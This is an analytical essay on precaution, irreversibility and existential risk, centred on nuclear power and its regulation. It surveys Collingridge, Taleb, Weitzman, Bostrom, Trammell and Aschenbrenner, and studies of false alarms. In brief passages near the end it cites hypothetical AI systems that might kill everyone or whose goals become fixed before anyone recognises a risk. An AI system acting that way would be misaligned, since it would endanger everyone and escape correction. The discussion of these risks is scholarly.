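Every choice is irreversible in one sense, because nobody can get the time back. Sunstein gives the example of someone who plays tennis all afternoon instead of working. Delaying an oil project by five years is also irreversible, because the oil will not be available when it otherwise would have been. In the worked example, a government that waits permanently loses the first 10. If irreversibility justifies precaution, it might seem to justify precaution against every choice, including the choice to delay.

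One reply is to count only changes that are large, long-lasting and bad. Losing a wisdom tooth, for example, is irreversible but too minor to need a special principle. On this view, irreversibility is just one of the things that make a harm serious, and an ordinary comparison of benefits and harms already includes seriousness.

The economists give a better reply, which is that the important question is whether a choice removes options people may want once they know more. After losing the first 10, the government can still choose whether to deploy the technology, but it has no choice left once it deploys a technology it cannot withdraw. On this view, irreversibility is also a matter of degree. If the government could keep the loss below 100 by withdrawing the technology if it proved harmful, deploying now would be better than waiting.

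Sunstein accepts this account but thinks it misses the loss of something unique. When a species of tiger dies out, no amount of money or of other animals replaces it. He does not claim that such things are infinitely valuable, and he says this way of thinking does not recommend any particular policy.

Scientists also use the word "irreversible" loosely. In *The concepts of irreversibility and reversibility in research on anthropogenic environmental changes*, Buhr, Lenzi and colleagues (2025) examined 91 papers in which the idea played a substantial part and found that about three-quarters did not define it. Some researchers mean that no reversal is possible, as with extinction, while others mean that reversal would take longer than people can reasonably wait.

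For a government, it also matters why a change is hard to reverse. If the obstacle is physical, as when a species goes extinct, the government can only try to prevent the change. If the obstacle is expense, the government can estimate the cost of reversal and include it in the decision, or make the company that profits set the money aside. In other cases reversal is possible and affordable, but so many people have come to depend on the technology that they won't allow it.

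### Collingridge's dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British technology scholar David Collingridge described how this third obstacle develops. When a technology is new, governments could easily change it, but they don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, companies have invested in it, workers have trained for it and other industries rely on it, so change is slow and expensive. *Social Control of Technological Risks* explains that many effects become evident only as a technology spreads. Wider use also makes any harm harder to stop. In the worked example, a technology that starts out reversible, with a possible loss of 20, might gradually become one with a possible loss of 200.

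Waiting does not solve the dilemma if people can learn a technology's effects only from widespread use. Collingridge recommended introducing technologies in small steps, keeping decisions decentralised and choosing designs that people can correct cheaply. Large reactors do badly by this standard because they cost billions of dollars and take years to build. American utilities ordered dozens before they had much experience running the first few.

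Britain's THORP plant shows how political lock-in can outlast a project's original purpose. Parliament approved it in 1978 to separate plutonium from spent fuel, partly for future reactors that would run on plutonium. The government decided in 1988 to wind down its work on those reactors, but THORP still opened in 1994, after foreign customers had signed contracts and helped pay for it. *Entrapment in large technology systems* (2000), which discusses lock-in in the nuclear industry, concludes that governments should pay much more attention to keeping infrastructure reversible and adaptable.

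Coal creates lock-in too. A coal plant can run for 40 years or more, and the mining unions' campaign against nuclear power in Britain shows how an established industry defends itself. Stopping a technology can even become dangerous. A solar geoengineering programme, for example, hides warming by reflecting sunlight, and that warming would return if the programme ended.

### Irreversibility on both sides of the nuclear choice

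Sunstein points out that a decision often involves irreversible losses whichever way it goes. The judge Richard Posner compared early cuts in greenhouse gas emissions to buying an option, because they make it cheaper to limit warming later if it turns out to be severe. Opponents replied that money spent on cutting emissions can't be recovered either, so governments should wait until they know whether they need to spend it. Sunstein expects the irreversible losses from warming to be larger, so he sides with Posner. He also notes that burning less fossil fuel may mean relying more on nuclear reactors, which carry irreversible risks of their own.

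Producing spent nuclear fuel is the most obvious irreversible choice. Half of the plutonium-239 in the fuel will still be there after 24,000 years, and no country can make the fuel harmless in the near future. But it is solid and stays where people put it. A country can keep it in steel and concrete casks for decades while engineers study disposal, which preserves nearly all the options as long as someone guards the casks.

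Land contaminated by a nuclear accident can be partly recovered. The main long-lived contaminant is usually caesium-137, half of which decays every 30 years. Around Chernobyl, more than 4,000 square kilometres are still closed after 40 years. Japan spent tens of billions of dollars cleaning up around Fukushima, much of it on removing topsoil. It has lifted evacuation orders for more than two-thirds of the evacuated land, but many former residents have not gone back.

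Carbon dioxide spreads through the whole atmosphere, and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change estimated in 2013 that 15–40% of what people emit will remain there for more than 1,000 years. Machines can remove it, but at great expense. The 42 reactors that American utilities cancelled after Three Mile Island would have prevented about 9.5 billion tonnes of emissions if they had replaced only coal. Removing that much at $100 a tonne, far less than companies now charge to capture it from the air, would cost $950 billion, or about $23 billion per reactor. Removal also would not reverse the deaths caused by coal smoke.

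A country that stops building reactors also loses the skill to build them, as France and the United States found when they started again. But the loss is not permanent, since Chinese companies learned to build reactors quickly after struggling with their first foreign designs. The loss is best counted as perhaps a decade of slow, expensive projects.

Irreversibility gives no general reason to prefer coal to reactors, and given the evidence about carbon dioxide, it favours reactors somewhat. The case for waiting was strongest for American utilities in the early 1970s, when they were about to learn a great deal about fires, pipes and operators from the first large reactors. Once demand slowed and utilities had spare capacity, they lost little by waiting. Where demand was still growing, though, a utility that put off a reactor usually built a coal plant instead, which was just as much a long-term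 commitment.

The argument applies differently to working reactors, because an owner can still close one next year but cannot reverse its dismantling. Japan shut down its reactors after Fukushima but kept most of them intact, and by the end of 2025 utilities had restarted 14. In Germany, owners began dismantling theirs, so reversing the phase-out would mean rebuilding or replacing much of the equipment. A country unsure about nuclear power should therefore be slower to dismantle a sound reactor than to cancel a planned one. But each extra year of operation adds some waste and a small chance of a serious accident, so this reasoning offers little support for letting a plant run with a suspected defect, as the NRC did at Davis-Besse.

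## Risks of ruin and the long-term future

In the case for waiting, an irreversible loss is just one more quantity to compare. In the worked example, a government that deployed a harmful technology could lose 200,000 lives, but society would survive and could still gain from other technologies. *Ruin* is a loss from which the affected system cannot recover, so no later gain can make up for it. A gambler who has lost everything and cannot place another bet is ruined in this sense. For humanity, ruin would mean extinction or a permanent collapse of civilisation.

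### How small risks add up

Suppose a society faces the same probability p of ruin every year, whatever happened in earlier years. It survives n years with probability (1 − p)^n, so the chance of ruin within n years is 1 − (1 − p)^n.

| Risk each year | Within 100 years | Within 1,000 years | Within 10,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 1% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 0.1% | 9.5% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 1% | 63% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

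These yearly risks are plausible. *The Great Downside Dilemma For Risky Emerging Technologies* (Baum, 2014) cites an analysis that put the chance of nuclear war at between 0.1% and 1% a year. At 1%, a war is more likely than not within 70 years, though it might not be ruinous.

*The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* (Taleb, Read and colleagues, 2014) uses this arithmetic to support a narrow but very strict version of the precautionary principle. Nassim Taleb, a former options trader who writes about rare events, and his co-authors reason that anyone willing to take a tiny risk of ruin once has the same reason to take it again, and will eventually be ruined. They conclude that people should treat any genuine risk of ruin as if ruin were inevitable.

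That conclusion follows only if the risk never shrinks towards zero. If the risk starts at 0.1% a year and halves every century, the total chance of ruin never exceeds about 18%. The formula is therefore a good argument against accepting a permanent risk, but a weaker one when the risk is brief.

### Why crops and not reactors

Taleb and colleagues want to apply their principle only to harm that can spread through a whole system. A pedestrian who misjudges the traffic may die, but the death does not cause other pedestrians to die, and some may learn from the mistake. An epidemic or a financial crash spreads, so one event can do more damage than all the others combined. Taleb and colleagues accept ordinary cost-benefit analysis for harm that stays local. If the harm could spread everywhere without limit, they want whoever proposes the activity to show with near certainty that it is safe. They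 argue that a clean record is not enough to show this, since a person can survive a round of Russian roulette even though the game is dangerous.

Taleb and colleagues apply the test to nuclear power and genetically modified crops, and reach opposite verdicts. A meltdown can do great harm, but mostly in one region, and scientists have studied the danger extensively. Governments can therefore compare the costs and benefits of reactors in the usual way. Engineered crops can breed with wild relatives, after which nobody can separate the genes. Nearly everyone also eats products made from corn, so any harm could be widespread. They conclude that the crops need severe limits.

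One of the strictest modern defences of precaution, by Taleb and colleagues, gives no general support for stopping reactors. They would invoke their principle against nuclear power "in large quantities", but they don't say how large. More reactors mean more accidents, but a meltdown in France does not cause one in Japan. Reactors could more plausibly lead to a global catastrophe through the spread of nuclear weapons, which Taleb and colleagues leave out of their discussion of nuclear energy.

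The verdict on engineered crops is much easier to dispute. A food that everyone eats can harm many people, but the harm does not spread by itself, and shops can stop selling the food. An escaped gene usually spreads far only if it helps wild plants survive, and many crop traits do not. Taleb and colleagues contrast engineering with traditional breeding, in which farmers weed out harmful varieties locally over generations. But breeders have used radiation and chemicals to create random mutations since the last century, and a popular new variety can be planted across a continent within years, however it was made. Engineered crops have been on the market for three decades without a disaster of this kind. That record cannot exclude a risk of 0.1% a year, but it is strong evidence against a risk of 10% a year, which would have left a 4% chance of three decades without a disaster.

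Another problem with the argument is that it treats the harm from ruin as infinite. Taleb and colleagues measure harm by how much is destroyed and for how long, and ruin lasts forever, so any chance of it outweighs every finite benefit. But restricting engineered crops also has some tiny chance of contributing to ruin, perhaps through a famine that leads to a nuclear war. Both choices then have infinite expected harm, and the principle forbids both, which is the objection Sunstein made to other strong versions of it. The principle also gives no reason to prefer a one-in-a-million chance of ruin to a 50% chance.

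They reply that some risks are practically zero. The Earth has survived trillions of small natural changes, so nobody needs to worry that scratching their nose will end the world. Yet they also write that a probability expected to be zero still produces infinities if there is any uncertainty about it. Nobody is certain about the effects of engineered crops, or of banning them. They dismiss the famine argument as deceitful and suggest using less American corn for fuel instead. That may be a better remedy for hunger, but it doesn't reduce the risk from a ban to zero.

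A government can avoid the problem of treating extinction as an infinite loss by treating it as an enormous but finite one, or by choosing the option with the lowest probability of ruin and using ordinary benefits to break ties. Both approaches require it to estimate probabilities, which assuming an infinite loss was supposed to make unnecessary.

### Weitzman's dismal theorem

The economist Martin Weitzman also arrived at an infinite loss, but he derived it from standard assumptions instead of building it into the definition of ruin. His *dismal theorem*, which he set out in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), combines two ideas. The first is that people have little evidence about extreme events, so the probability they should assign to ever worse outcomes falls only slowly, a pattern statisticians call a *fat tail*. The second is that, in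 the formulas economists commonly use, the value of an extra dollar rises without limit as people approach having nothing.

Suppose an extra dollar is worth 100 times as much to people whose consumption has fallen to a tenth of today's, and 10,000 times as much if it has fallen to a hundredth. If the chances of these outcomes are 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000, each adds 1 to the average value of an extra dollar in the future. If the pattern continues without end, a fall to a thousandth adds another 1, as does each further tenfold fall. The average is then infinite, and a society that acted on it would give up nearly everything now to leave slightly more for later.

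Weitzman limited the loss from a climate catastrophe in his analysis by putting a very large but finite value on the survival of civilisation, much as regulators put a value on preventing one death. The best climate policy then depends heavily on that value and on the chance of extreme warming. Using 22 studies and a rough allowance for carbon released by warming soils and seabeds, he estimated a 5% chance that doubling greenhouse gases would eventually cause more than 10°C of warming. He called such numbers "wildly uncertain", and they now look high. In 2021 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change judged it very likely that a doubling of carbon dioxide would cause between 2°C and 5°C of warming, though its figure leaves out some of the slow releases of carbon that worried Weitzman.

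William Nordhaus, who pioneered the economics of climate change, made the main criticism in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009), which concluded that the theorem holds only under limited conditions. In the example, if the probability fell by a factor of 1,000 at each step instead of 100, the steps would add 0.1, then 0.01, then 0.001, and so on, for a total of about 0.11. The average is also finite if the value of an extra dollar stops rising at some point.

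In *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique*, Weitzman (2009) replied that the basic ideas mattered more to him than the particular mathematics. He noted that Nordhaus's own models used the same kind of formula for the value of consumption. If that formula gives absurd answers in extreme cases, he argued, the moderate policies those models recommend also depend on a doubtful choice. Nordhaus is right that Weitzman's infinite expected loss depends on specific assumptions. But Weitzman's practical point, that an analysis that omits unlikely disasters may omit most of the expected loss, holds even if that loss is finite.

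### Bostrom on delay and extinction

Putting a value on the survival of civilisation requires a view about people who do not exist yet. *Longtermists*, who hold that protecting the distant future is among the most important moral tasks, value civilisation's survival enormously. In an influential version of their argument, the philosopher Nick Bostrom begins by agreeing with those who complain about forgone benefits.

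Bostrom (2003) argued in *Astronomical Waste* that delaying technological development causes an enormous loss, because humanity might one day settle other star systems. He assumed that ten billion people could live around each of the ten trillion stars in our supercluster of galaxies. On that assumption, every second of delay forgoes more than ten trillion potential lives. This might seem an overwhelming reason to develop technology as fast as possible.

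Bostrom drew the opposite conclusion, arguing that a delay of more than 10 million years would be worth a one-percentage-point reduction in *existential risk*, the risk of extinction or of permanently losing most of humanity's potential. Galaxies last for billions of years, so even a long delay loses only a small part of what humanity could achieve, while extinction loses all of it. If a settled galaxy would support the same number of good lives each year for a billion years, raising the chance of survival by one percentage point is worth 1% of that time, or 10 million years.

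The result depends on counting lives that will exist only if humanity survives. Total utilitarians count them because they want the largest possible sum of well-being. Others hold that morality concerns only people who exist or will exist anyway. Bostrom calculated that, on this view, sudden extinction would take about 40 years of life from each of the six billion people alive when he wrote. Reducing the risk by one percentage point would then save an expected 2.4 billion life-years. If each death takes ten years of life, the newer estimates of air pollution's toll imply that preventing every death from fossil-fuelled electricity would take about 90 to 220 years to save as many. There is still a strong reason to avoid extinction, but the forgone benefits are no longer trivial by comparison.

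Bostrom added that people who hold this view may have a special reason to want technology to advance quickly. If it could greatly extend life, anyone who died before then would miss an enormous benefit, so people with this view would have to weigh the risk of dying of old age against the risk of a catastrophe.

The gain in safety must also last. Suppose humanity avoids a disaster this century but then faces a 0.1% chance of extinction every year. It can expect to survive for only about 1,000 more years, so one percentage point of extra safety now is worth about ten years, not 10 million. The argument therefore depends on what longtermists call a *time of perils*, a dangerous period followed by a much safer one. The philosopher David Thorstad objects that longtermists have mostly asserted this claim without a strong defence.

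Even if both premises hold, the argument can justify too much. With a billion years at stake, reducing extinction risk by one in a billion would be worth delaying everything by a year. Nobody can estimate risks so precisely, and a delay meant to reduce the risk might easily increase it. Building reactors, for example, could lower the risk from climate change and raise the risk from nuclear weapons. A total utilitarian would care much more about the balance of those effects than about deaths from coal smoke.

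### The urn of inventions and Baum's dilemma

In 2019 Bostrom compared inventing to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be an invention that by default destroys the civilisation that makes it. His *vulnerable world hypothesis* is that if technology keeps advancing, humanity will eventually draw a black ball, unless governments become much better at preventing individuals from causing mass destruction and at cooperating with one another.

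Nuclear weapons could have been what Bostrom calls a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. They require enriched uranium or plutonium, which only a large industrial effort can produce. Physicists did not know this when they began, and Bostrom asked what would have happened if anyone could make a bomb from sand in a microwave oven. Trial and error, which Wildavsky defended, would not have helped in that case, because one angry person could have destroyed a city before anyone worked out a defence.

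The hypothesis doesn't show that the urn contains a black ball. Bostrom's possible remedies include intensive surveillance of everyone and much stronger global government, and he acknowledged that both could lead to tyranny. A permanent global tyranny would itself be an existential catastrophe. Inventions affect one another, unlike balls in an urn. A vaccine can make an engineered virus much less dangerous, so a society that stops inventing also gives up possible protection.

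Seth Baum, who studies global catastrophes, described a harder case, in which the same technology might either rescue civilisation or destroy it. He called this the "great downside dilemma". Before the first atomic bomb test in 1945, some physicists worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. They calculated that this was extremely unlikely, but in their report they still called further work "highly desirable". The military went ahead with the test because it hoped the bomb would end the war.

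According to Baum, the right choice about a technology depends on what would happen without it. He imagined an artificial intelligence with a 50% chance of killing everyone, in a world where humanity has a 60% chance of dying out from other causes. If the AI would remove those other dangers, launching it raises the chance of survival from 40% to 50%. His other main case is solar geoengineering, which a war or pandemic could interrupt. The warming it had masked would then return quickly. Baum thought that if civilisation could endure ordinary warming, it might be best to abstain from geoengineering, however unlikely an interruption was. That conclusion holds only if ordinary warming carries no risk of collapse.

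Baum also noticed that desperate people are more willing to take large risks. Cutting emissions and poverty makes dangerous technologies less tempting, so forgoing a safer technology that would help do this can increase existential risk later. For example, a country that gives up reactors and burns coal instead adds to the warming that might one day persuade governments to try geoengineering.

### When faster growth is safer

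These arguments for delay all assume that standing still is reasonably safe. The economists Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner deny this in *Existential Risk and Growth* (2024). They start with a world in which the risk each year depends only on which technologies exist. In such a world, a society that takes 200 years to get through a stage with a 0.1% yearly risk of catastrophe has an 18% chance of being destroyed on the way. Developing twice as fast cuts the time to 100 years and the chance to 9.5%. If the society stops at that stage, catastrophe is eventually certain.

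More generally, let δ be the risk per year, and let X be the cumulative risk, which is δ added up over all future time. The probability of surviving indefinitely is then e^(−X). Faster progress reduces X because society spends less time at each level of technology. This is true even if the next few levels are more dangerous and faster progress raises δ in some years, because society has to pass through those levels anyway.

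Faster progress helps only if the total risk over time is finite, so the risk in each period must eventually decline towards zero. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an economic reason it might. As people become richer, an extra dollar of consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose, so they are willing to pay more for safety. On this account, risk rises at first and later falls, a pattern called a *Kuznets curve* after the economist Simon Kuznets, who proposed one for inequality.

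In their main model, this effect is strong enough for long-term survival only if γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value, is greater than 1. In Gollier and colleagues' simplest case, the prospect of learning justifies holding back only if γ is below 1. A society that would become much more careful as it grew richer may therefore have less reason to wait for new knowledge.

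Trammell and Aschenbrenner illustrated the model with γ at 1.5, economic growth of 2% a year and a present risk of 0.1% a year. In this example, risk rises for about another 25 years and then falls, and civilisation has about a 65% chance of surviving. The 65% is not a forecast, because they chose some of the values to make the curve clear. Jumping ahead by ten years raises the chance of survival by about 0.7 percentage points, which by Bostrom's arithmetic is worth a delay of 7 million years. If the model is right, a total utilitarian should favour faster growth almost entirely because it makes people safer, rather than richer.

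The conclusion changes if the danger comes from developing new technologies, not from having them. If each experiment carries the same risk whenever it happens, doing experiments sooner doesn't change the total risk, and stopping before the dangerous ones is safest. To allow for other cases, Trammell and Aschenbrenner make yearly risk proportional to the speed of progress raised to a power ζ, which nobody has measured. If safety policy stays the same, doubling the speed multiplies the risk of each step by 2^(ζ−1). That risk halves if ζ is 0, stays the same if ζ is 1 and doubles if ζ is 2, as it might if rushed researchers make more mistakes. Better safety policy can offset some of this increase.

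The model also assumes that governments balance safety against consumption sensibly. In *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, an online discussion of an early draft, one commenter objected that rival countries may build dangerous weapons out of fear of one another, however rich they are. An online *Summary* of Thorstad's work adds that the 2020 version linked risk to consumption, although technology is a more plausible source of the worst dangers. The 2024 version links risk to technology and to how far society restricts its use. Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe this answers Thorstad, but it does not answer the objection about rivalry. Aschenbrenner had warned in a draft that catastrophe may be unavoidable if risk grows quickly with the size of the economy and research yields less and less.

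In a revised version of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the growth rate with the least risk is typically above zero and may be high. That rate could still be lower than the present one, though some readers have taken the result as a case against slowing down at all. The business newsletter 2PM, in *Strategy* (2026), told executives that risk is "outrun", not eliminated by waiting. The 2024 paper states explicitly that it is not an argument against regulating risky technologies, and mentions Andreessen as someone whose views it does not support. In the model, much of the benefit of growth comes from making people rich enough to afford strict regulation.

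In a 2024 paper, the economist Charles Jones supposed that AI raises growth to 10% a year but brings a 1% yearly risk of extinction. With γ at 1, the best policy is to use AI for about 40 years, accepting roughly a one-in-three chance of extinction for a 55-fold rise in consumption. With γ at 2 or more, people should accept far less risk, because extra wealth soon adds little to their lives. They should accept more if AI would also help them live longer. Jones assumed that people are safe without AI, an assumption Trammell and Aschenbrenner reject. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) describes a further danger specific to AI. If a system's goals become fixed before anyone recognises a risk, the later shift towards safety may never happen.

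### Changing the order of inventions

Governments can speed up some technologies while slowing others. In 2002 Bostrom proposed *differential technological development*, which means delaying dangerous technologies and hastening beneficial ones, especially those that protect people from the dangers. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give the example of supporting vaccines while discouraging tools for engineering pathogens, and say this may reduce the risk of pandemics more than changing the speed of all research.

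One of their calculations shows why the order matters. It assumes that protective measures improve on a fixed timetable while dangerous technology advances separately. If the danger grows with the square root of time, the total risk is finite and civilisation has about a 14% chance of surviving. If it grows with time to the power 1.5, protection never catches up and the chance is zero. Faster growth is reliably safer in their simplest model only because everything that affects risk speeds up together.

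Delaying a risky technology until protection against it is ready, a form of differential development, has an advantage over a ban because people may still get the technology's benefits later. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) argues that even several years of differential development could be quite valuable if AI is about to transform research.

Delaying only dangerous technologies is difficult because the same research can often be used for both protection and harm. Research on how a virus evades immunity, for example, may help people make vaccines or bioweapons. Officials choosing which technologies to delay also face Collingridge's dilemma, which is that a technology's effects are hard to predict early on, but the technology is hard to control once it is widely used. A country that delays building a weapon may also let a rival build it first.

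Nuclear technology is easier than most to divide into safer and more dangerous parts. A country can run reactors on imported fuel without building the enrichment and reprocessing plants that could supply a bomb. A differential policy would help countries obtain reactors and a guaranteed supply of fuel while limiting the spread of enrichment and reprocessing. The United Arab Emirates, for example, gave up both in a 2009 agreement with the United States and now has four large reactors.

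## What the nuclear case can teach about other technologies

The argument's fifth premise is an analogy between decisions about nuclear power and decisions about other technologies. The analogy is weak if nuclear power is an unusual example, or if the other technology lacks whatever made caution about reactors so harmful. Writers who think societies are too fearful chose nuclear power because the loss looks large, but asbestos could be chosen to support the view that societies are too careless. To find out which error is more common, researchers need to select cases without regard to their outcomes.

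### Counting false alarms

The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings*, published in 2001, describes 14 hazards on which governments were slow to act. Its editors also asked industry for examples of needless precaution but received none they thought suitable, although critics of precaution had published many such examples. In *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (2007), Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner collected 88 alleged false alarms, most of them from four works, and accepted only four as genuine.

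Hansen and Tickner explain the criteria in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter of the agency's second volume. Regulators must have acted against a suspected risk, and later evidence must give at least "high confidence", meaning 67–95%, that the activity did not pose that risk. Their list of cases divides as follows.

| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 | Acid rain |
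| Evidence still uncertain | 32 | Mobile phones and brain tumours |
| Alarm that led to no regulation | 11 | The measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine and autism |
| Critics considered only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| One risk traded against another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False alarm | 4 | Saccharin |

Two of the four false alarms did not involve restricting a technology. In 1971 American officials planned for extra corn because they wrongly expected a blight to ruin the harvest again. In 1976, after a new strain of swine flu infected twelve soldiers and one died, President Ford decided to vaccinate the whole population. The epidemic never came, but about 40 million people received the vaccine, which appeared to cause a rare nerve disease in a few of them. One adviser had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until the flu spread, but officials thought distribution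 would then take too long.

The other two were restrictions. From 1977 American law required a cancer warning on saccharin, a sweetener that caused bladder tumours in rats through a process that does not seem to occur in people. The FDA approved no new uses of radiation to kill germs in food from the late 1960s until the early 1980s. Hansen and Tickner think this did little harm, because clean food handling can achieve the same result. But they cite an American government estimate that the benefits of irradiating food would be more than twice the costs.

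The number of false alarms is low partly because the study's test is whether a risk existed, not whether the technology's benefits outweighed it. The study lists DDT, an insecticide that harms wildlife but also prevents malaria, as a real risk. That classification doesn't show whether restricting DDT saved lives. By the same test, restricting reactors could hardly ever count as a false alarm, because reactors can melt down.

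Some of Hansen and Tickner's reasons for rejecting the nuclear example are stronger than others. They point out that by late 1975 American utilities had deferred 122 of 191 planned or unfinished plants and cancelled nine, further evidence that money troubles did much to end the orders. They also say that critics ignored waste and the high cost of nuclear electricity. A high cost gives a utility reason not to build a reactor, but it does not make the public's fear of radiation more accurate. They do not compare deaths from reactors with deaths from coal.

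Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, objected that the study called many uncertain risks "real", for example by treating regulators' deliberately cautious assumptions as true values and statistical associations as proof of cause. The 32 unresolved cases matter even more, because if all of them proved to be needless restrictions, false alarms would rise from four to 36, or 41% of the total.

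In an article published by Cambridge Network, the Scientific Alliance, an advocacy group, complained that the definition excludes alarms that lead to no regulation. The article misreports how the study classified the MMR vaccine, but the vaccine is a good example of the problem. Health agencies never stopped recommending it, yet many British parents refused it and vaccination rates fell. Fear can therefore lead people to forgo a technology's benefits even when regulators take no action.

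Allan Mazur of Syracuse University used a fairer sample. He began with 31 controversies between 1948 and 1971 that another researcher had listed in a 1977 book, when many were still unresolved. According to Resources' *True Warnings and False Alarms*, a review of his book, 18 of the 31 warnings proved valid. Valid warnings came more often from ordinary research at recognised institutions than from officials or campaigners, and the amount of news coverage was unrelated to whether a warning was valid. Mazur counted only warnings, though, and a government may ignore a mistaken warning or respond to a valid one with a rule that does more harm than good.

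### Three missed warnings

British factory inspectors warned about asbestos dust in 1898, but Britain did not ban the last type of asbestos until 1999. WHO's *Asbestos* (2024) estimates that exposure at work still kills more than 200,000 people a year worldwide. By comparison, the 42 American reactors cancelled after Three Mile Island would have prevented about 240,000 deaths over 32 years, even if all their power had replaced coal.

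The warning about leaded petrol came in 1924, when dozens of workers at an American refinery went to hospital with lead poisoning and five died. Almost all petrol contained lead until the 1970s, according to Arab News' *Leaded petrol runs out of gas, century after first warnings*, and Algeria became the last country to stop selling leaded petrol for cars in 2021. The United Nations estimates that ending its use prevents more than 1.2 million early deaths a year, which is more than the 0.9 million deaths a year that *Environmental lead risk in the 21st century* attributes to lead from all remaining sources. Both numbers rely on uncertain estimates of how much lead contributes to heart disease.

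Governments responded faster to the threat to the ozone layer, which shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. In 1974 chemists warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy the layer. The United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978, seven years before scientists reported the hole over Antarctica, and in 1987 governments signed a treaty to limit production worldwide. The EPA has estimated that the treaty and its later amendments will prevent about 2.3 million skin cancer deaths among Americans born between 1890 and 2100. Yet the 88 alleged false alarms include ozone destruction, global warming and lung cancer from other people's smoke, so some critics of precaution have plainly mistaken true warnings for false ones.

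### Why false alarms are hard to prove

When people miss a warning about a harmful technology, the harm leaves evidence, such as patients, medical records and lawsuits. A false alarm is harder to prove, because researchers must show that the restricted technology would have been safe enough, and the best evidence is long use, which the restriction prevents. Reactors have a safety record because France and other countries kept building them and the United States kept running the ones it had. If every government had banned reactors in 1960, nobody could now calculate their deaths per TWh. Nuclear power is therefore unusually well documented, and technologies that governments stopped at the start may never appear on any list of false alarms.

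Precaution that works can look needless. edie's *Precautionary principle important for decision-makers, new research shows* mentions the Millennium Bug as a possible false alarm for future study. Programmers spent years repairing computers that might have failed on 1 January 2000, and few failed. We would expect few failures whether the repairs were essential or mostly unnecessary.

Missed warnings also go uncounted if nobody traces the harm to its source, and regulators may be more willing to believe that a product is safe than that it is harmful. Zwanenberg (2025) found that regulatory bodies routinely accepted incomplete or flawed evidence of safety but looked for any reason to dismiss evidence of harm. Because both errors are undercounted by unknown amounts, neither a list of false alarms nor a list of missed warnings can show whether societies are too cautious overall.

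### What made caution about reactors costly

The nuclear case is useful for working out when caution does more harm than good, which depends heavily on what would replace the technology. Over 40 years, a 1-gigawatt reactor prevents about 7,900 deaths if it replaces coal and 960 if it replaces gas. Suppose its worst accident would kill 48,000 people, roughly the toll of the worst accident in Rasmussen's study. Building the reactor then saves lives on average if the chance of that accident over 40 years is below about 16% where the alternative is coal, or 2% where it is gas. The historical rate of core melts implies about a 0.6% chance of a melt over that period, and few melts would kill so many people. If the alternative were as safe as wind power, the reactor would prevent almost no deaths, and there would be no health reason to accept the risk.

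The size of the worst case matters just as much. If the worst accident could kill 48 million people instead of 48,000, the 16% threshold would fall to 0.016%, well below the historical rate of core melts. The low death rate of past reactors would then not be enough to defend nuclear power, because a few decades of operation cannot rule out a chance that small.

Allowing a technology for a while is less dangerous if people can stop it later. Owners can close a reactor, but, as Collingridge warned, many technologies become harder to restrict as they spread. *Regulation of Emerging Risks* (2016) gives the examples of e-cigarettes and fracking, which had no powerful lobby to defend them until they were in wide use. Opinion can also turn suddenly against a technology, as it might against driverless cars after one notorious crash.

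The last feature is whether the decision can be left to those who bear the risk. Suppose ten countries can each release something that spreads worldwide, and each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly thinking it safe. The chance that at least one releases it is about 65%. A reactor accident can contaminate neighbouring countries, but a country cannot seriously endanger the whole world by building an ordinary power plant.

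| Question for any technology | Nuclear power |
|---|---|
| Is the worst case bounded? | Yes for a reactor accident, which harms mainly one region; no if a nuclear programme contributes to a nuclear war |
| Can people stop it and undo its effects? | Owners can close reactors, but waste and some contaminated land remain |
| How harmful is what people use instead? | Very harmful if it is coal, much less so if it is gas, and hardly at all if it is wind or solar power |
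| Does waiting bring knowledge? | A great deal while the first large reactors were starting up, but little about new designs once orders had stopped |
| Can one actor impose the risk on everyone? | Not by running a reactor, though a country that uses its fuel plants to make weapons can |

Caution did the most harm where a country with growing electricity demand burned coal instead of building reactors under existing safeguards against the spread of nuclear weapons. The strength of an argument from nuclear power to another technology depends on how closely the two match on these five questions.

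### Rules that limit both errors

A government has options between a ban and unlimited use. Kaivanto (2025), in *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle*, models the losses from restricting a safe technology (a false alarm) and from allowing a harmful one (a missed warning). Kaivanto concludes that regulators should restrict a technology when the expected loss from a false alarm is small enough relative to that from a missed warning, allow it when the ratio is large enough, and wait and monitor in between. This middle range disappears if people do not trust the science at all, because evidence cannot change their minds and each group acts on its own guess about the losses.

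Staged trials keep a technology in the middle range by limiting how many people it can harm. In 2006 researchers in London gave an experimental antibody, TGN1412, to six healthy volunteers within about an hour. All six suffered organ failure, though they survived. The trial prevented a much larger disaster, but the researchers would probably have harmed only one person if they had waited after the first injection. European regulators later advised leaving time between doses for the first few volunteers. The OECD recommends a similar stepwise approach to hydrogen fuel, whose risks are partly unknown.

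An expiry date forces a government to reconsider a restriction. Saccharin's warning label had no effective expiry date and lasted until 2000. A date achieves little, however, if the restriction is easy to renew. Swiss voters approved a five-year ban on growing engineered crops in 2005, and parliament has extended it repeatedly, even though a national research programme reported in 2012 that it had found no harm to health or the environment. A stronger rule would let the restriction lapse unless its supporters produced new evidence.

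Liability gives companies a reason to be careful without banning their technology, and insurers who must pay for accidents will try to estimate the risk. In 1976 insurers refused to cover the makers of the swine flu vaccine, so Congress made the federal government liable. More than 4,100 lawsuits followed, and the government paid $83 million in compensation. Injured people could be compensated, but the manufacturers had less reason to be careful than if they had faced the claims themselves. American law has also capped the liability of reactor owners since 1957. Liability works badly for harms that exceed a company's assets or that nobody can trace, such as most cancers from small doses of radiation.

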